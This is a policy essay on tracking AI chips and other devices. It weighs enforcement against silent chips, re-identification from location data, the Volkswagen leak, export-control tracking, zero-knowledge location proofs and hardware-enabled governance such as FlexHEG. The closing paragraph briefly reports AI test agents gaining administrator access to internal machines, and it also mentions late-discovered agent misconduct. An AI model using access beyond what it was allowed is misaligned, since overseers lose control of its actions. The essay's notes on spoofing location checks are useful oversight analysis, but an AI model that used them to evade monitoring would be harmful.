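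B × diverted silent chips > C × honest silent chips

If 2% of honest chips are offline, B has to be more than 4.2 times C (1,990 divided by 475). If 0.1% are offline, B has to be more than about a fifth of C. If 60% of honest chips never enrolled, B has to be more than 127 times C.

A query easily passes this test in most cases, because C is tiny and one message can cover all of a company's chips. Shutting down every silent chip is much harder to justify. At 2%, it would cut off about four honest chips for each diverted one, and with opt-in enrolment the figure would be 127. Some of those honest chips might be running software for a hospital.

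An overseer can also be too cautious. If it never goes beyond sending messages, the smugglers can reply and keep all 475 silent chips, and deterrence weakens. Suppose a smuggler expects to gain $20,000 from each diverted chip and to lose $200,000 if caught. A smuggler who cares only about the money will continue only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Following up on silent chips raises that chance even when the tracking equipment has failed. The size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the diversions that did not happen.

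A sensible compromise is for the overseer to start with a query and choose later steps based on how the operator behaves. An honest company with a failed switch can name the fault, give a repair date and let an inspector in. If it does all three, the overseer loses little by waiting. Refusing a visit is usually more suspicious than a missing signal, because a broken cable does not explain a refusal. But an operator may have genuine security reasons for keeping a particular inspector out, so the overseer could offer a different one before penalising the company.

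Halting sales is a natural response to a refusal because it does not interrupt chips already in use. It puts the most pressure on a company that is still growing. A company that already has all the chips it wants may not care, and a halt does not recover those chips, as in the Megaspeed case.

Even strong formal pressure may not restore oversight if an operator resists it. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, more than a year after inspectors had lost track of the uranium. The four countries that proposed the resolution still hoped that Iran would "work with the Agency in good faith", according to the UK government (2026). Two months later, the inspectors were still waiting to return, and the IAEA was suggesting gradual steps that might make this possible.

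Automatic shutdown would avoid these delays because it needs no cooperation at the time. But a command to stop cannot reach a chip that has no network connection. To stop disconnected chips, the mechanism would have to shut down any chip that did not receive renewed permission. An outage at the overseer's servers could then disable thousands of chips at once, even though their owners had followed the rules. A grace period of several weeks would protect most of those chips, but it would also let a smuggler keep using smuggled chips for the same several weeks.

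Drone pilots already have to land if Remote ID fails, which is reasonable because a drone is usually safer on the ground. Shutting down a data centre is not as simple, because its customers may depend on the work it is doing. While tracking is off, an overseer could let existing jobs continue but withhold permission for new ones, provided the cloud company can block new jobs without stopping existing ones.

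## What does tracking expose, and to whom?

An operator may have a legitimate reason to switch tracking off. A delivery driver may not want her employer to know which clinic she visits after work, and an army may not want a chip maker to know where it keeps its computers. The harm depends heavily on the device. Tracking a phone or a car usually means following a person home, which isn't true of the server in Dublin.

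### How a few locations identify a person

Companies often replace the names in location records with random numbers before sharing them, but this gives little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analyzed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which showed each person's position by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four of these points were enough to distinguish 95% of the people from everyone else in the data.

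Few people share several places and times. Suppose that any one point matches 1% of the people in the data (an invented figure) and that the points are independent. The expected number of other people who match all four is:

1,500,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.015

Real points are not independent, since neighbours may commute to the same district, so this calculation makes people look more distinctive than they are.

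A unique record still has no name on it. To identify the person, someone has to know a few places where they were, and when. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) gives location-tagged social media posts as one possible source of this information. An employer or a former partner usually already knows where the person lives and works.

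Farzanehfar and colleagues found that two points were enough to single out about 70% of people in three months of location records from a million people. Some researchers had argued that people would be much harder to pick out in a larger dataset, and one estimate was that only 1% would be unique among about 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues show that the method behind this estimate always gives the lowest possible answer. When they applied it to a sample of 200,000 people, in which two points singled out 86%, it predicted 30% for the full million.

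One paper's model estimates that four location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper also proves a lower limit of 22%, assuming that people move independently of one another. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

The figure varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* finds that four points identify nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, and that more points raise this only to about 80%. The phone records in these studies contain a point only when somebody uses the phone, whereas a connected car can report its position on every journey.

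### The Volkswagen leak

In December 2024, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online for months. According to DPA's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), the data included owners' contact details and precise locations for 460,000 of the cars (466,000 according to Electrek, 2024).

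Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* traces the leak to incorrect settings in two of Cariad's applications. The leak exposed only drivers who had connected their cars to the internet and signed up for online services. For Volkswagen and Seat models, the coordinates were accurate to within 10 cm and showed where drivers had parked, according to PPC Land. The data also recorded when drivers switched their cars on and off, according to a European Parliament member's question to the European Commission (Złotowski, 2025, *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*). Together, these records could show when someone left home, where they went and how long they stayed.

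The exposed cars included 35 from the Hamburg police and some belonging to drivers at the US Air Force's Ramstein base, according to Motor1. Electrek reports that cars belonging to suspected employees of an intelligence service were also exposed. An intruder could have found such people without a staff list by searching for cars that parked at the agency every morning and looking up where those cars were parked overnight.

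The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, learned of the leak from a whistleblower and told Cariad on 26 November. Volkswagen said the leak did not affect passwords or payment data. According to Electrek, a reasonably skilled person could have got in, but a statement quoted by Evertiq says it took a high level of expertise and a lot of time to get past several security mechanisms. Cariad also said that it did not combine the data to build profiles of individuals, but an intruder could have done so because Cariad had kept the records.

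### Workers who operate machines

A machine's telemetry also records what its operator does. If a forklift's data shows that it stood still from 10:15 to 10:40, the driver's manager can see when she took a break and for how long. An overseer who collects data on a warehouse robot may also learn a lot about the people working beside it.

In December 2023, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, partly over data from the handheld scanners that staff use to process items. The system flagged when a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more, and some shorter interruptions. CNIL accepted that Amazon needs live data to run a warehouse, but objected to a system that could require workers to justify every pause. Amazon disputed the findings.

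The European Court of Human Rights was more permissive about a tracker in a company car. An employer fired a Portuguese sales representative after using GPS records to argue that he had overstated his business mileage and accusing him of tampering with the tracker. In *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), the court ruled against him by four votes to three. He had known about the tracker, and the Portuguese appeal court had used only the distances he drove, not the places he visited. An employer that used the places an employee visited could face a different result.

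### What privacy law covers

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits what the police can obtain, but not what a car maker or private employer can collect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of cell-tower records without a warrant, because such records can reveal nearly everywhere a person has been.

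The court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence warrant" for Google's records of phones near the bank. (Geofencing a chip would change how the chip behaves, but a geofence warrant does not change how a phone behaves.) The warrant covered every phone within 150 metres from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. Google first supplied data on 19 users without naming them. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

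The government argued that no search had occurred because police had looked at too little data and Chatrie had given the data to Google voluntarily. Six of the nine justices concluded that it was a search, though one of them did so for different reasons. The majority noted that Google's service located phones to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. Google had also repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on without telling them in the prompt how often it would record their location.

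The police had a warrant, and the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether it was valid. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the ruling would not affect the outcome for Chatrie (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). But it will affect later investigations because police can no longer argue that a short period of location history is exempt, according to Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*.

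The reasoning would probably extend to a car maker's records of a driver's journeys, though the court did not decide that. It helps drone pilots less, because their aircraft fly in the open air, as the court in *Brennan v. Dickson* stressed. It helps a company with chips in a data hall even less, because the chips' location does not reveal anyone's movements.

European law restricts companies as well as the police. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers location data about any identifiable person. Replacing a name with a random number does not take the data outside the law if somebody could reasonably work out who the person is. A company that tracks a driver or a robot's operator has to:

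- have a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh (an employee's consent rarely counts, because refusing the boss is difficult);
- tell people what it collects and why, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose;
- collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them;
- keep the data secure, and normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it;
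- assess the risks in advance if the tracking is likely to pose a high risk to people.

These duties matter for AI oversight because much of the useful data is already collected for other purposes. If a robot maker collected movement data to predict repairs, and the data also identified workers, it would need a legal basis for the new use before giving the data to an AI auditor. A law requiring such audits could provide that basis.

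The GDPR protects data about people, so it usually doesn't cover the location of a company's chips. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives companies some protection. The maker of a connected product may use the product's non-personal data only under a contract with the user, and may not use it to undermine the user's commercial position. These rules should cover most vehicles and industrial robots, but they may not cover a rented server, because the Act excludes products whose main function is to process data for someone other than the user.

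### What chip data reveal about a company or an army

Activity data can reveal a company's plans. Suppose a laboratory's 10,000 chips run steadily at high power for 60 days, and then the load drops and becomes irregular. A rival who saw the readings could guess that a training run had just ended and that a new model might follow. If the chips were as fast as H100s and achieved 40% utilisation, the rival could also estimate that the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

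A list of chips and sites reveals less, but a rival could still learn from it that the laboratory was expanding, and a hostile state could learn which building to attack.

The chip maker also has an interest in the data. NVIDIA runs the service that receives Fleet Intelligence readings, and it sells chips to the same customers. If it could see that a customer's chips were always busy, it would know that the customer badly needed more and might be willing to pay a higher price. NVIDIA is not known to have used the readings to set prices, but a customer would have good reason to want a contract that forbids it.

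Location data can endanger military users even when it contains no names. In January 2018, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria. Few other people in those areas used the app, so the soldiers' running routes stood out. A large group of advanced chips in a remote place with no known commercial owner might stand out in the same way.

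Deleting the location field would not be enough to hide such a site, because the software also collects other data, including internet addresses and timestamps. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, quoted in Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*, notes that these data could still reveal a device's location in practice.

### China's objections to the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 chip might contain tracking or remote shut-off functions. NVIDIA had weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules so that it could sell the chip in China. AWP's *China befragt Nvidia zu Sicherheit bei KI-Chips* reports that the regulator cited American sources rather than technical findings of its own. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips, and AI experts had reportedly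 described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shut-off technology as ready for use.

NVIDIA denied the claim within days. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the company said: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware." It compared building in a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake.

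China's evidence showed that some people in Washington wanted a hidden function in future chips, not that the H20 contained one. The week after the summons, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve tracking (Lee, Amin and Lun, *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*). A Chinese buyer could reasonably believe NVIDIA's denial about the H20 and still worry about the next chip, or about a later software update.

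China also had commercial and political reasons to raise doubts about American chips, since it wants its companies to rely less on them. The summons alone does not show how much of China's concern was about security.

NVIDIA's defence has become slightly weaker since then. In 2025, it argued that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is still software that the customer installs and can stop. But because of NVIDIA's decision of 30 November 2026, it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds that want to keep buying from NVIDIA.

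China does not appear to have responded publicly to that decision by 4 December. Its angriest statements that November were about the new US licensing rules. On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rules economic coercion (IBTimes UK, *China Threatens Retaliation*). The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures (Tom's Hardware, *China threatens 'countermeasures'*). On 4 December, Guo responded to Jensen Huang's Senate testimony by objecting to the treatment of trade and technology as security issues (JawaPos, *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*). He was commenting on smuggled chips, not on Fleet Intelligence.

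### When tracking software helps an attacker

A tracker is an extra piece of software with access to a device and a network connection. Both are useful to an attacker.

In September 2018, the Slovak security company ESET described malicious software that it called LoJax, after LoJack, a legitimate program that helps owners find stolen laptops. LoJack is designed to be hard to remove, because a thief may erase the disk. Attackers altered copies of LoJack to contact their own servers instead of the LoJack vendor's. They also built a separate component that hid in a computer's firmware and restored the altered program if someone reinstalled the operating system. ESET attributed the work to Sednit, a group that US authorities link to Russian military intelligence, and said the targets included government organisations in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe.

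LoJax shows how useful a tracker can be to attackers after a break-in. Security products may ignore a program they recognise as legitimate, and an owner may not notice if it reports to a different address. The case does not show that installing a tracker lets attackers in, because the attackers had to gain control of a computer by other means before they could install their version. They also did not need to break into the anti-theft company's service.

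A chip tracker that is hard to remove would carry more risk than one the owner could uninstall. But an overseer worried about smugglers would prefer the tracker that is hard to remove, since smugglers would uninstall the other. Firmware that accepts only signed code would reduce the risk for both.

Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree are a more direct example of unwanted reporting. In September 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and other security researchers reported that the company's G1 humanoid robot sent sensor readings and information about its software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The researchers did not show that anyone had misused the data, and a maker can have ordinary reasons to monitor how its robots perform. But owners who do not know about the reports cannot take them into account when deciding whether to use the robot in a hospital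 or a weapons factory.

The G1's reports exposed information, but earlier that year two researchers had found a more serious problem in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service, and someone with the right key could use it to control the robots over the internet. Unitree said that hackers had obtained the key to a service run by another company, and that its newer robots were not affected.

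### Does a location check create a backdoor?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act could make American chips less secure. Makers would sell the same chips to American and allied governments, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might be able to use it to locate chips in military systems, or even to disrupt or disable them. Old chips could keep any flaws for years. The group also fears that tracking would lead to a kill switch, because the Senate's version of the bill called for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

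The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a timed location check can be transparent software under the owner's control. The software would use the secure channels NVIDIA already uses for attestation, and would not read the customer's models or be able to stop the chip.

Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy works closely with the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, and has long campaigned against government access to encrypted systems. The Action Fund campaigns for the bill, so it has a reason to play down the risks.

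The Action Fund and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy use the word "backdoor" differently. The Action Fund means hidden, undocumented access to a system, so a published location check is not a backdoor by its definition. The Center is worried about any mandatory mechanism that an attacker could exploit, even a publicly known one. It is more useful to ask what someone who controlled the mechanism could do than whether it counts as a backdoor.

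| Ability | Example | What misuse could cause | Does a timed location check need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Fleet Intelligence readings | Exposure of sites, plans or people | Yes, but only the chip's identity and rough location |
| Change the device | A software update | Hidden malicious software or false reports | Only to install and update the check |
| Disable the device | A remote shut-off | Sudden outages or political pressure | No |

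The privacy objections apply to reading data, and are strongest for detailed activity data and for devices that track people. The Action Fund points out that NVIDIA's monitoring tools already collect far more than a location check accurate to about 50 miles would. This is a good argument for customers who already use those tools, because the check would add little, but a weak one for a defence ministry that sends NVIDIA no data.

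LoJax shows the risk of software that can change a device. A location check that only reads data still needs someone to install and update it, and an attacker who took over the updates could replace it with other software. The Action Fund says the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, which is plausible for a software update, but the added software could have its own flaws.

Objections to a kill switch concern a mechanism that can disable a chip, and a timed location check does not need one. On this point, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy is mostly objecting to what a later law might require. But the Action Fund overstates its answer when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the bill only avoids requiring them.

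Monitoring software can also disable a computer by accident. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent out a faulty update to its monitoring program. The program ran so deep in the operating system that one error could stop the whole machine. Software with fewer privileges would be much less likely to crash a computer.

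Opponents of chip tracking often cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted phone calls but let the US government decrypt them. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly describes this flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's finding is better evidence that people will evade a mandatory mechanism than that outsiders will break in through it. Unlike a location check, Clipper also gave access to the content of private calls.

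A well-designed location check adds some risk, but it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. TRT World reports that security specialists think makers can build the check without weakening the chip or exposing customers' information. An operator can't judge this from a promise alone, and would need to see the code and have independent experts test it.

### Good reasons to switch tracking off

Some of the best reasons for a gap in tracking are about security. If attackers break into a server, staff may disconnect it from the network to stop them, which also stops its reports. If researchers find a serious flaw in the tracking program, the safest response may be to turn it off until the maker fixes it. An overseer who punished every gap would give operators a reason to leave a hacked or vulnerable machine online.

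Some data centres are never connected to the internet because they handle secret work. The Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would let such sites rely on inspections or signed statements instead. A cloud company may also have promised a customer, such as a hospital, not to send activity data to anyone else.

People have their own reasons for turning off tracking. A worker who takes a company van home should normally be able to turn off its tracker in the evening, and someone leaving a violent partner may need to stop a shared car from reporting its location. In both cases, an overseer would lose little information about an AI system.

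These reasons justify gaps of different lengths. A company that disconnects a hacked server can reconnect it after the repair and show the overseer its record of the incident. A secret military site may have to stay offline for as long as it operates, and the overseer would need an inspector with security clearance to count its chips.

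## Can a tracking system reveal less and still be trusted?

An operator that has to disclose less has fewer reasons to switch tracking off. To enforce an export licence for the Dublin server, an overseer needs to know only that the server is still in a permitted country, not its cabinet number, its power readings or the name of the laboratory renting it. But those details can help the overseer check whether the reported location is true, so without them the overseer needs another reason to believe it.

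### Ways to ask for less

In their IAPS study, Brass and Aarne describe location checks as a way for chip owners to make claims that others can verify, without letting a regulator monitor the chips unilaterally. An owner could then make the least revealing claim that satisfies the rule. Designers can limit what a claim discloses in several ways.

| Design choice | What it hides | What it still reveals | Whom someone must trust |
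|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer for a region | Coordinates | Whether the device is in the region | Whoever measures the location |
| Less frequent reports | Moves and activity between reports | The position at each report | The operator, between reports |
| Short retention | Older records | Everything recent | Whoever promises to delete the data |
| Third-party auditor | Details, from the regulator and the maker | The result, and all the details to the auditor | The auditor |
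| Open-source agent | Nothing by itself | The same data, but the operator can see what leaves | Whoever builds and installs the program |
| Reports that cannot change the device | Nothing, but it limits what an attacker can do | The same data | Whoever supplies updates |
| Changing identifiers | Links between reports, from outsiders | The number of devices, and often their internet address | Whoever can match old and new identifiers |

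A yes-or-no answer about whether chips are in a given country can reveal which building they are in. If the cloud company has only one data centre in Ireland, a rival who learns that the chips are in Ireland knows they are in that data centre. The landmark servers also see the chips' internet address and exact reply times, so whoever runs the servers has to be trusted to discard this data.

Brass and Aarne expect regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips, such as all those one customer bought, over individual chips. A single answer for 5,000 chips would hide how the customer divides them between sites, but someone would still have to check every chip to produce it.

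An overseer could decide how often a site should report by starting with how much computing the site can do between reports. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes nearly ten months on 1,000 chips, about a month on 10,000 chips, and only three days on 100,000 chips. A monthly report would be frequent enough for the smallest site, but the largest could finish ten such runs between reports.

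Deleting data early protects people if there is a leak, but it can destroy evidence. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, by reviewing old records. If the company had deleted agent logs after 30 days, it might never have found out. One compromise is to delete detailed readings early, keep the results of checks for years, and stop all deletion while an investigation is open. Agent logs would need to be kept longer than temperature readings, because people may discover an agent's misconduct late.

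Publishing an agent's code mainly reassures the operator. NVIDIA already publishes the code for its Fleet Intelligence agent, so customers can read it and see what the agent sends. The overseer gains less, because a dishonest operator can easily alter open-source code.

Changing identifiers, like the session identifiers planned for drones, make it harder for an overseer to count devices. If a chip could pick a new identifier at any time, it could respond ten times and be counted as ten chips. The chip could instead compute one identifier a month from its secret key and the date. Repeated responses within a month would then show up as duplicates, while an outsider could not link March's identifier to April's. The overseer would need a way to confirm that each identifier came from a genuine chip that had followed this rule.

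### Proving a location without revealing it

A device can also prove that it is in an area while keeping its coordinates secret. Jens Ernstberger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a method for this, which the university's *Hexagons for data protection* (2025) explains. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

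1. The device starts with its coordinates, which it does not share.
2. It converts them to a cell in a grid of hexagons that covers the Earth. The cells range from large regions to parts of a street, so the user can choose how precise to be.
3. It computes a proof that it did the conversion correctly and that the result was the cell it names.
4. The verifier checks the proof using the name of the cell and the published conversion rule.

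If x stands for the secret coordinates, f for the conversion and C for the cell, the device proves this statement:

"I know an x for which f(x) = C."

The conversion needs operations such as square roots and trigonometric functions. Earlier systems often did the arithmetic with whole numbers, which could introduce errors and security flaws. Ernstberger and colleagues wrote their proofs for floating-point numbers, the standard format in which computers store decimals. TUM reports that a device can compute the proof in less than a second. In a prototype that lets two people check whether they are near each other, computing the proof took 0.26 seconds. Both times are short enough for hourly or daily checks.

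On its own, however, the proof shows only that the device converted x correctly, not that x is the device's own position. A server in Shenzhen could take the coordinates of a point in Dublin from a map, use them as x, and produce a valid proof, because those coordinates do lie in the Dublin cell.

The proof therefore needs an input that the operator cannot choose. A trusted satellite receiver could sign its coordinates together with a nonce from the verifier, and the device would then prove a longer statement:

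"I know an x and a signature s such that f(x) = C and s is a trusted receiver's signature on x and this nonce."

The verifier would learn neither x nor s. But if someone fed the receiver fake satellite signals, it would sign false coordinates and the proof would still pass.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for phones, vans and drones than for AI chips. A van's receiver calculates its exact position, which a proof can keep private. A landmark server measures a chip's distance directly from its reply times, and the server's operator can simply report yes or no on whether the chip is close enough. A zero-knowledge proof would add little unless the overseer wanted to check the operator's calculation without seeing the reply times.

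The user also has to limit the number of proofs. If a driver's phone proves every hour which neighbourhood she is in, the list of neighbourhoods shows her route, and a few of them may be enough to identify her. A single proof at the end of the day that her van never left its delivery area would reveal much less.

### Checking rules inside the hardware

Some researchers want the hardware to check what a chip is doing as well as where it is, and to report only the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called FlexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data entering or leaving the chip.

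Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations. The guarantee processors would count the operations on their own chips and combine the counts over encrypted connections. They would then sign a statement that the run had stayed below the limit. The overseer would not learn the exact total, the training data or anything about how the model works.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The circuit could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

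Another part of the proposal, though, would let outsiders stop a chip. For example, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever issued the updates could use them to change the rules, or could disable chips by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who the issuer would be. The options range from the chip's owner to a group of states, a set number of which would have to agree. A FlexHEG could therefore disclose far less than Fleet Intelligence while giving someone much more power over the chip. A defence ministry worried about kill switches would probably accept this arrangement only if it could veto updates.

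Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes chips that meter their own computing, including FlexHEG designs, as needing research and development, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If those companies began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. It is also unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down, since all the chip's data would have to pass through it.

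Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. Research funding has been modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) estimated that a grant round for FlexHEG would distribute $1 million to $4 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of work, including location verification. Those sums can pay for designs and prototypes, but chip companies would have to pay for production.

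Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other designs. One would spread about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no enclosure would protect them. The other would use the counters that H100s already have for operations and data traffic. This option is the cheapest, but it is also the easiest to cheat because operators can reach the counters through the firmware. Ansari suggests using the counters first, with cooperative cloud companies, and developing sealed designs for use where there is less trust.

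He also argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like nuclear inspectors' equipment, rather than tamper-proof. This is a more realistic goal. A broken seal is enough if an inspector will see it and the operator will face consequences, but a seal does not stop someone who no longer cares about being caught.

Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on them and lets outsiders verify which program is running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such systems already provide several of the functions people want from FlexHEG, although most hardware does not yet support the full set. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft report on protecting cloud workloads this way, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, in May 2026. An auditor could use confidential computing to run a program that reads a cloud company's logs and releases only a pass or a fail.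 The auditor would never see the logs, but false logs could still produce a wrong result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters would copy the light in the data centre's fibre-optic cables, and a device would store a timestamped hash of the traffic. An overseer could later ask to see a random sample of the original data and compare it with the hashes. Each side would contribute to the random choice, so neither could control it.

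The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which ordinary hardware could handle. The components exist, but the full system is still a concept. A hash also protects data only if nobody can guess it. If an AI system's answers followed a standard template, a dishonest overseer could hash likely answers until one matched.

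### Three designs for one data centre

Suppose a company in Malaysia has 10,000 AI chips and the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to know whether any have gone to China. The bureau could rely on continuous telemetry to the chip maker, on a monthly check by an auditor, or on inspections alone.

In the first design, continuous telemetry, each server reports every two minutes, and the maker asks about any chip that has been missing from the reports for 24 hours. In the second, an auditor times every chip's reply on a random day each month and tells the Bureau only whether all the chips passed. In the third, inspectors visit on a random day each year and check 300 chips. The two-minute interval comes from one of NVIDIA's example configurations, and the rest of these schedules are assumptions.

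Random dates stop the operator from preparing for a check, but they make the gaps between checks uneven. With a fixed monthly date, a diverted chip would go unchecked for 15 days on average and 30 at most. With a random day in each 30-day month, the average rises to 17.5 days and the maximum to nearly 60. With one random visit a year, the average is about seven months and the maximum nearly two years.

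| | Continuous telemetry to the maker | Monthly regional check through an auditor | Inspection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | About a day if the chip goes silent, possibly never if it keeps reporting under its old place name | 17.5 days on average, nearly 60 at most | About 7 months on average, with a 5% chance of missing a loss of 100 chips at each visit |
| Disclosure | Detailed activity, to a company that also sells the chips | A pass or fail to the Bureau, and chip identities and reply times to the auditor | Serial numbers, and whatever the inspectors see |
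| Security exposure | Software on every server that is always connected, and a large store of data at the maker | A small program that needs a connection once a month, and the auditor's list of sites | No new software, but strangers in the building |
| Yearly cost | $20,000 in staff time (assumed), as the software is free | $35,000 to $55,000 (partly assumed) | $40,000 for one visit (assumed) |
| When a device goes silent | The maker sees the gap within minutes and asks after a day (assumed) | The auditor finds out at the next check, then asks or visits | Nobody notices until the next visit |

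The auditor's cost is based on 500 sites sharing a landmark network, which IAPS estimates would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and on each site paying $30,000 for the auditor's time. If only 50 sites shared the network, each would pay $80,000 to $280,000. The auditor's check is therefore reasonably priced only if many sites join.

For an ordinary commercial data centre, the auditor's check offers the best balance, provided the auditor makes occasional random visits. The check measures location from outside, which Fleet Intelligence is not known to do, and gives the Bureau little information it does not need. The auditor could time the chips daily but report to the Bureau only monthly, unless a chip failed the check. That would cut the detection time to about a day without giving the Bureau any more routine data, although the program would need a daily connection.

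Avellar warns that an attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. Requiring two separately managed landmarks to agree would make this harder. For a site that does secret work and has no internet connection, the Bureau would still have to rely on inspections, and either accept slower detection or pay for more visits.

An operator may want continuous telemetry anyway, because it is useful for maintenance. The maker could then tell the auditor when a chip stops reporting, without sharing the power readings or the customer's workload.

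### Who should hold the data

O'Gara and colleagues say that hardware monitoring will need rules on how third parties may access information and act on it. No single party is well placed to hold all the data. The chip maker understands the data but sells to the companies it would be watching. The operator has a motive to alter unfavourable records. A regulator has the legal power to investigate, but a leak from its database could expose every site at once.

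Regulators can also find new uses for data they have already collected, as the FAA did when it opened its drone registration details to other agencies in 2023. A law on chip tracking could set out the permitted uses from the start and require a court order for any others.

An independent auditor could sensibly hold the list of chips and sites, but Avellar notes that the United States has no system for accrediting auditors of chip exports. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays may also be reluctant to report bad news. The Bureau could instead assign auditors to sites and set the fees that operators pay them.

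The detailed readings could stay with the operator. Each day, the operator would send the auditor a hash of that day's readings. If the Bureau opened an investigation, the auditor could demand the readings and check them against the hashes. The operator could not rewrite March's data in June without the auditor noticing, although the hashes would not show whether the readings were false from the start.

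### Who may switch reporting off

Operators sometimes need to stop reporting quickly, so requiring permission in every case would be unsafe. It is better to let the right person stop reporting and require them to explain why soon afterwards. The limits below are illustrative and do not come from any existing law.

| Reason | Who decides | When the auditor is told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or serious software flaw | The operator's security staff | Within 24 hours | 7 days, renewable with evidence |
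| Planned maintenance | The site manager | 3 days before | 2 days |
| Secret work | The regulator | Before the work begins | 1 year, with inspections |
| A worker's private use of a vehicle | The worker | Not at all | Until the next shift |

For the first three, the operator would log which devices were affected, the reason, the start time, the expected end and the name of the person who decided. The auditor would keep a copy that the operator could not edit. Because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, the operator could first log a general reason such as "security" and add the details after the repair.

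When an exemption expired, the operator would have to resume reporting or apply for a renewal. Otherwise the auditor would treat the missing reports as an unexplained gap and start asking questions. Automatic expiry matters because people forget temporary exceptions and because a long exemption can hide broken equipment. The Army helicopter in the collision over Washington had not transmitted ADS-B Out for 730 days before the crash. The auditor could require a site with a year-long exemption to switch reporting on briefly during each inspection, on an isolated connection if necessary.

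Once reporting resumed, the auditor would check that the same chips were responding and were still in the permitted region. A company that declared a security emergency every month would get a visit, even if each explanation sounded reasonable.

An AI agent that manages servers should not be able to authorise switching off their tracking reports. OpenAI's test agents gained administrator access to internal machines, so a rule in the agent's instructions would not be enough. The operator could require approval from two employees, using security keys they carry, and send the log entry to the auditor before the reports stop. In an emergency, staff could still pull the network cable and log the reason afterwards.
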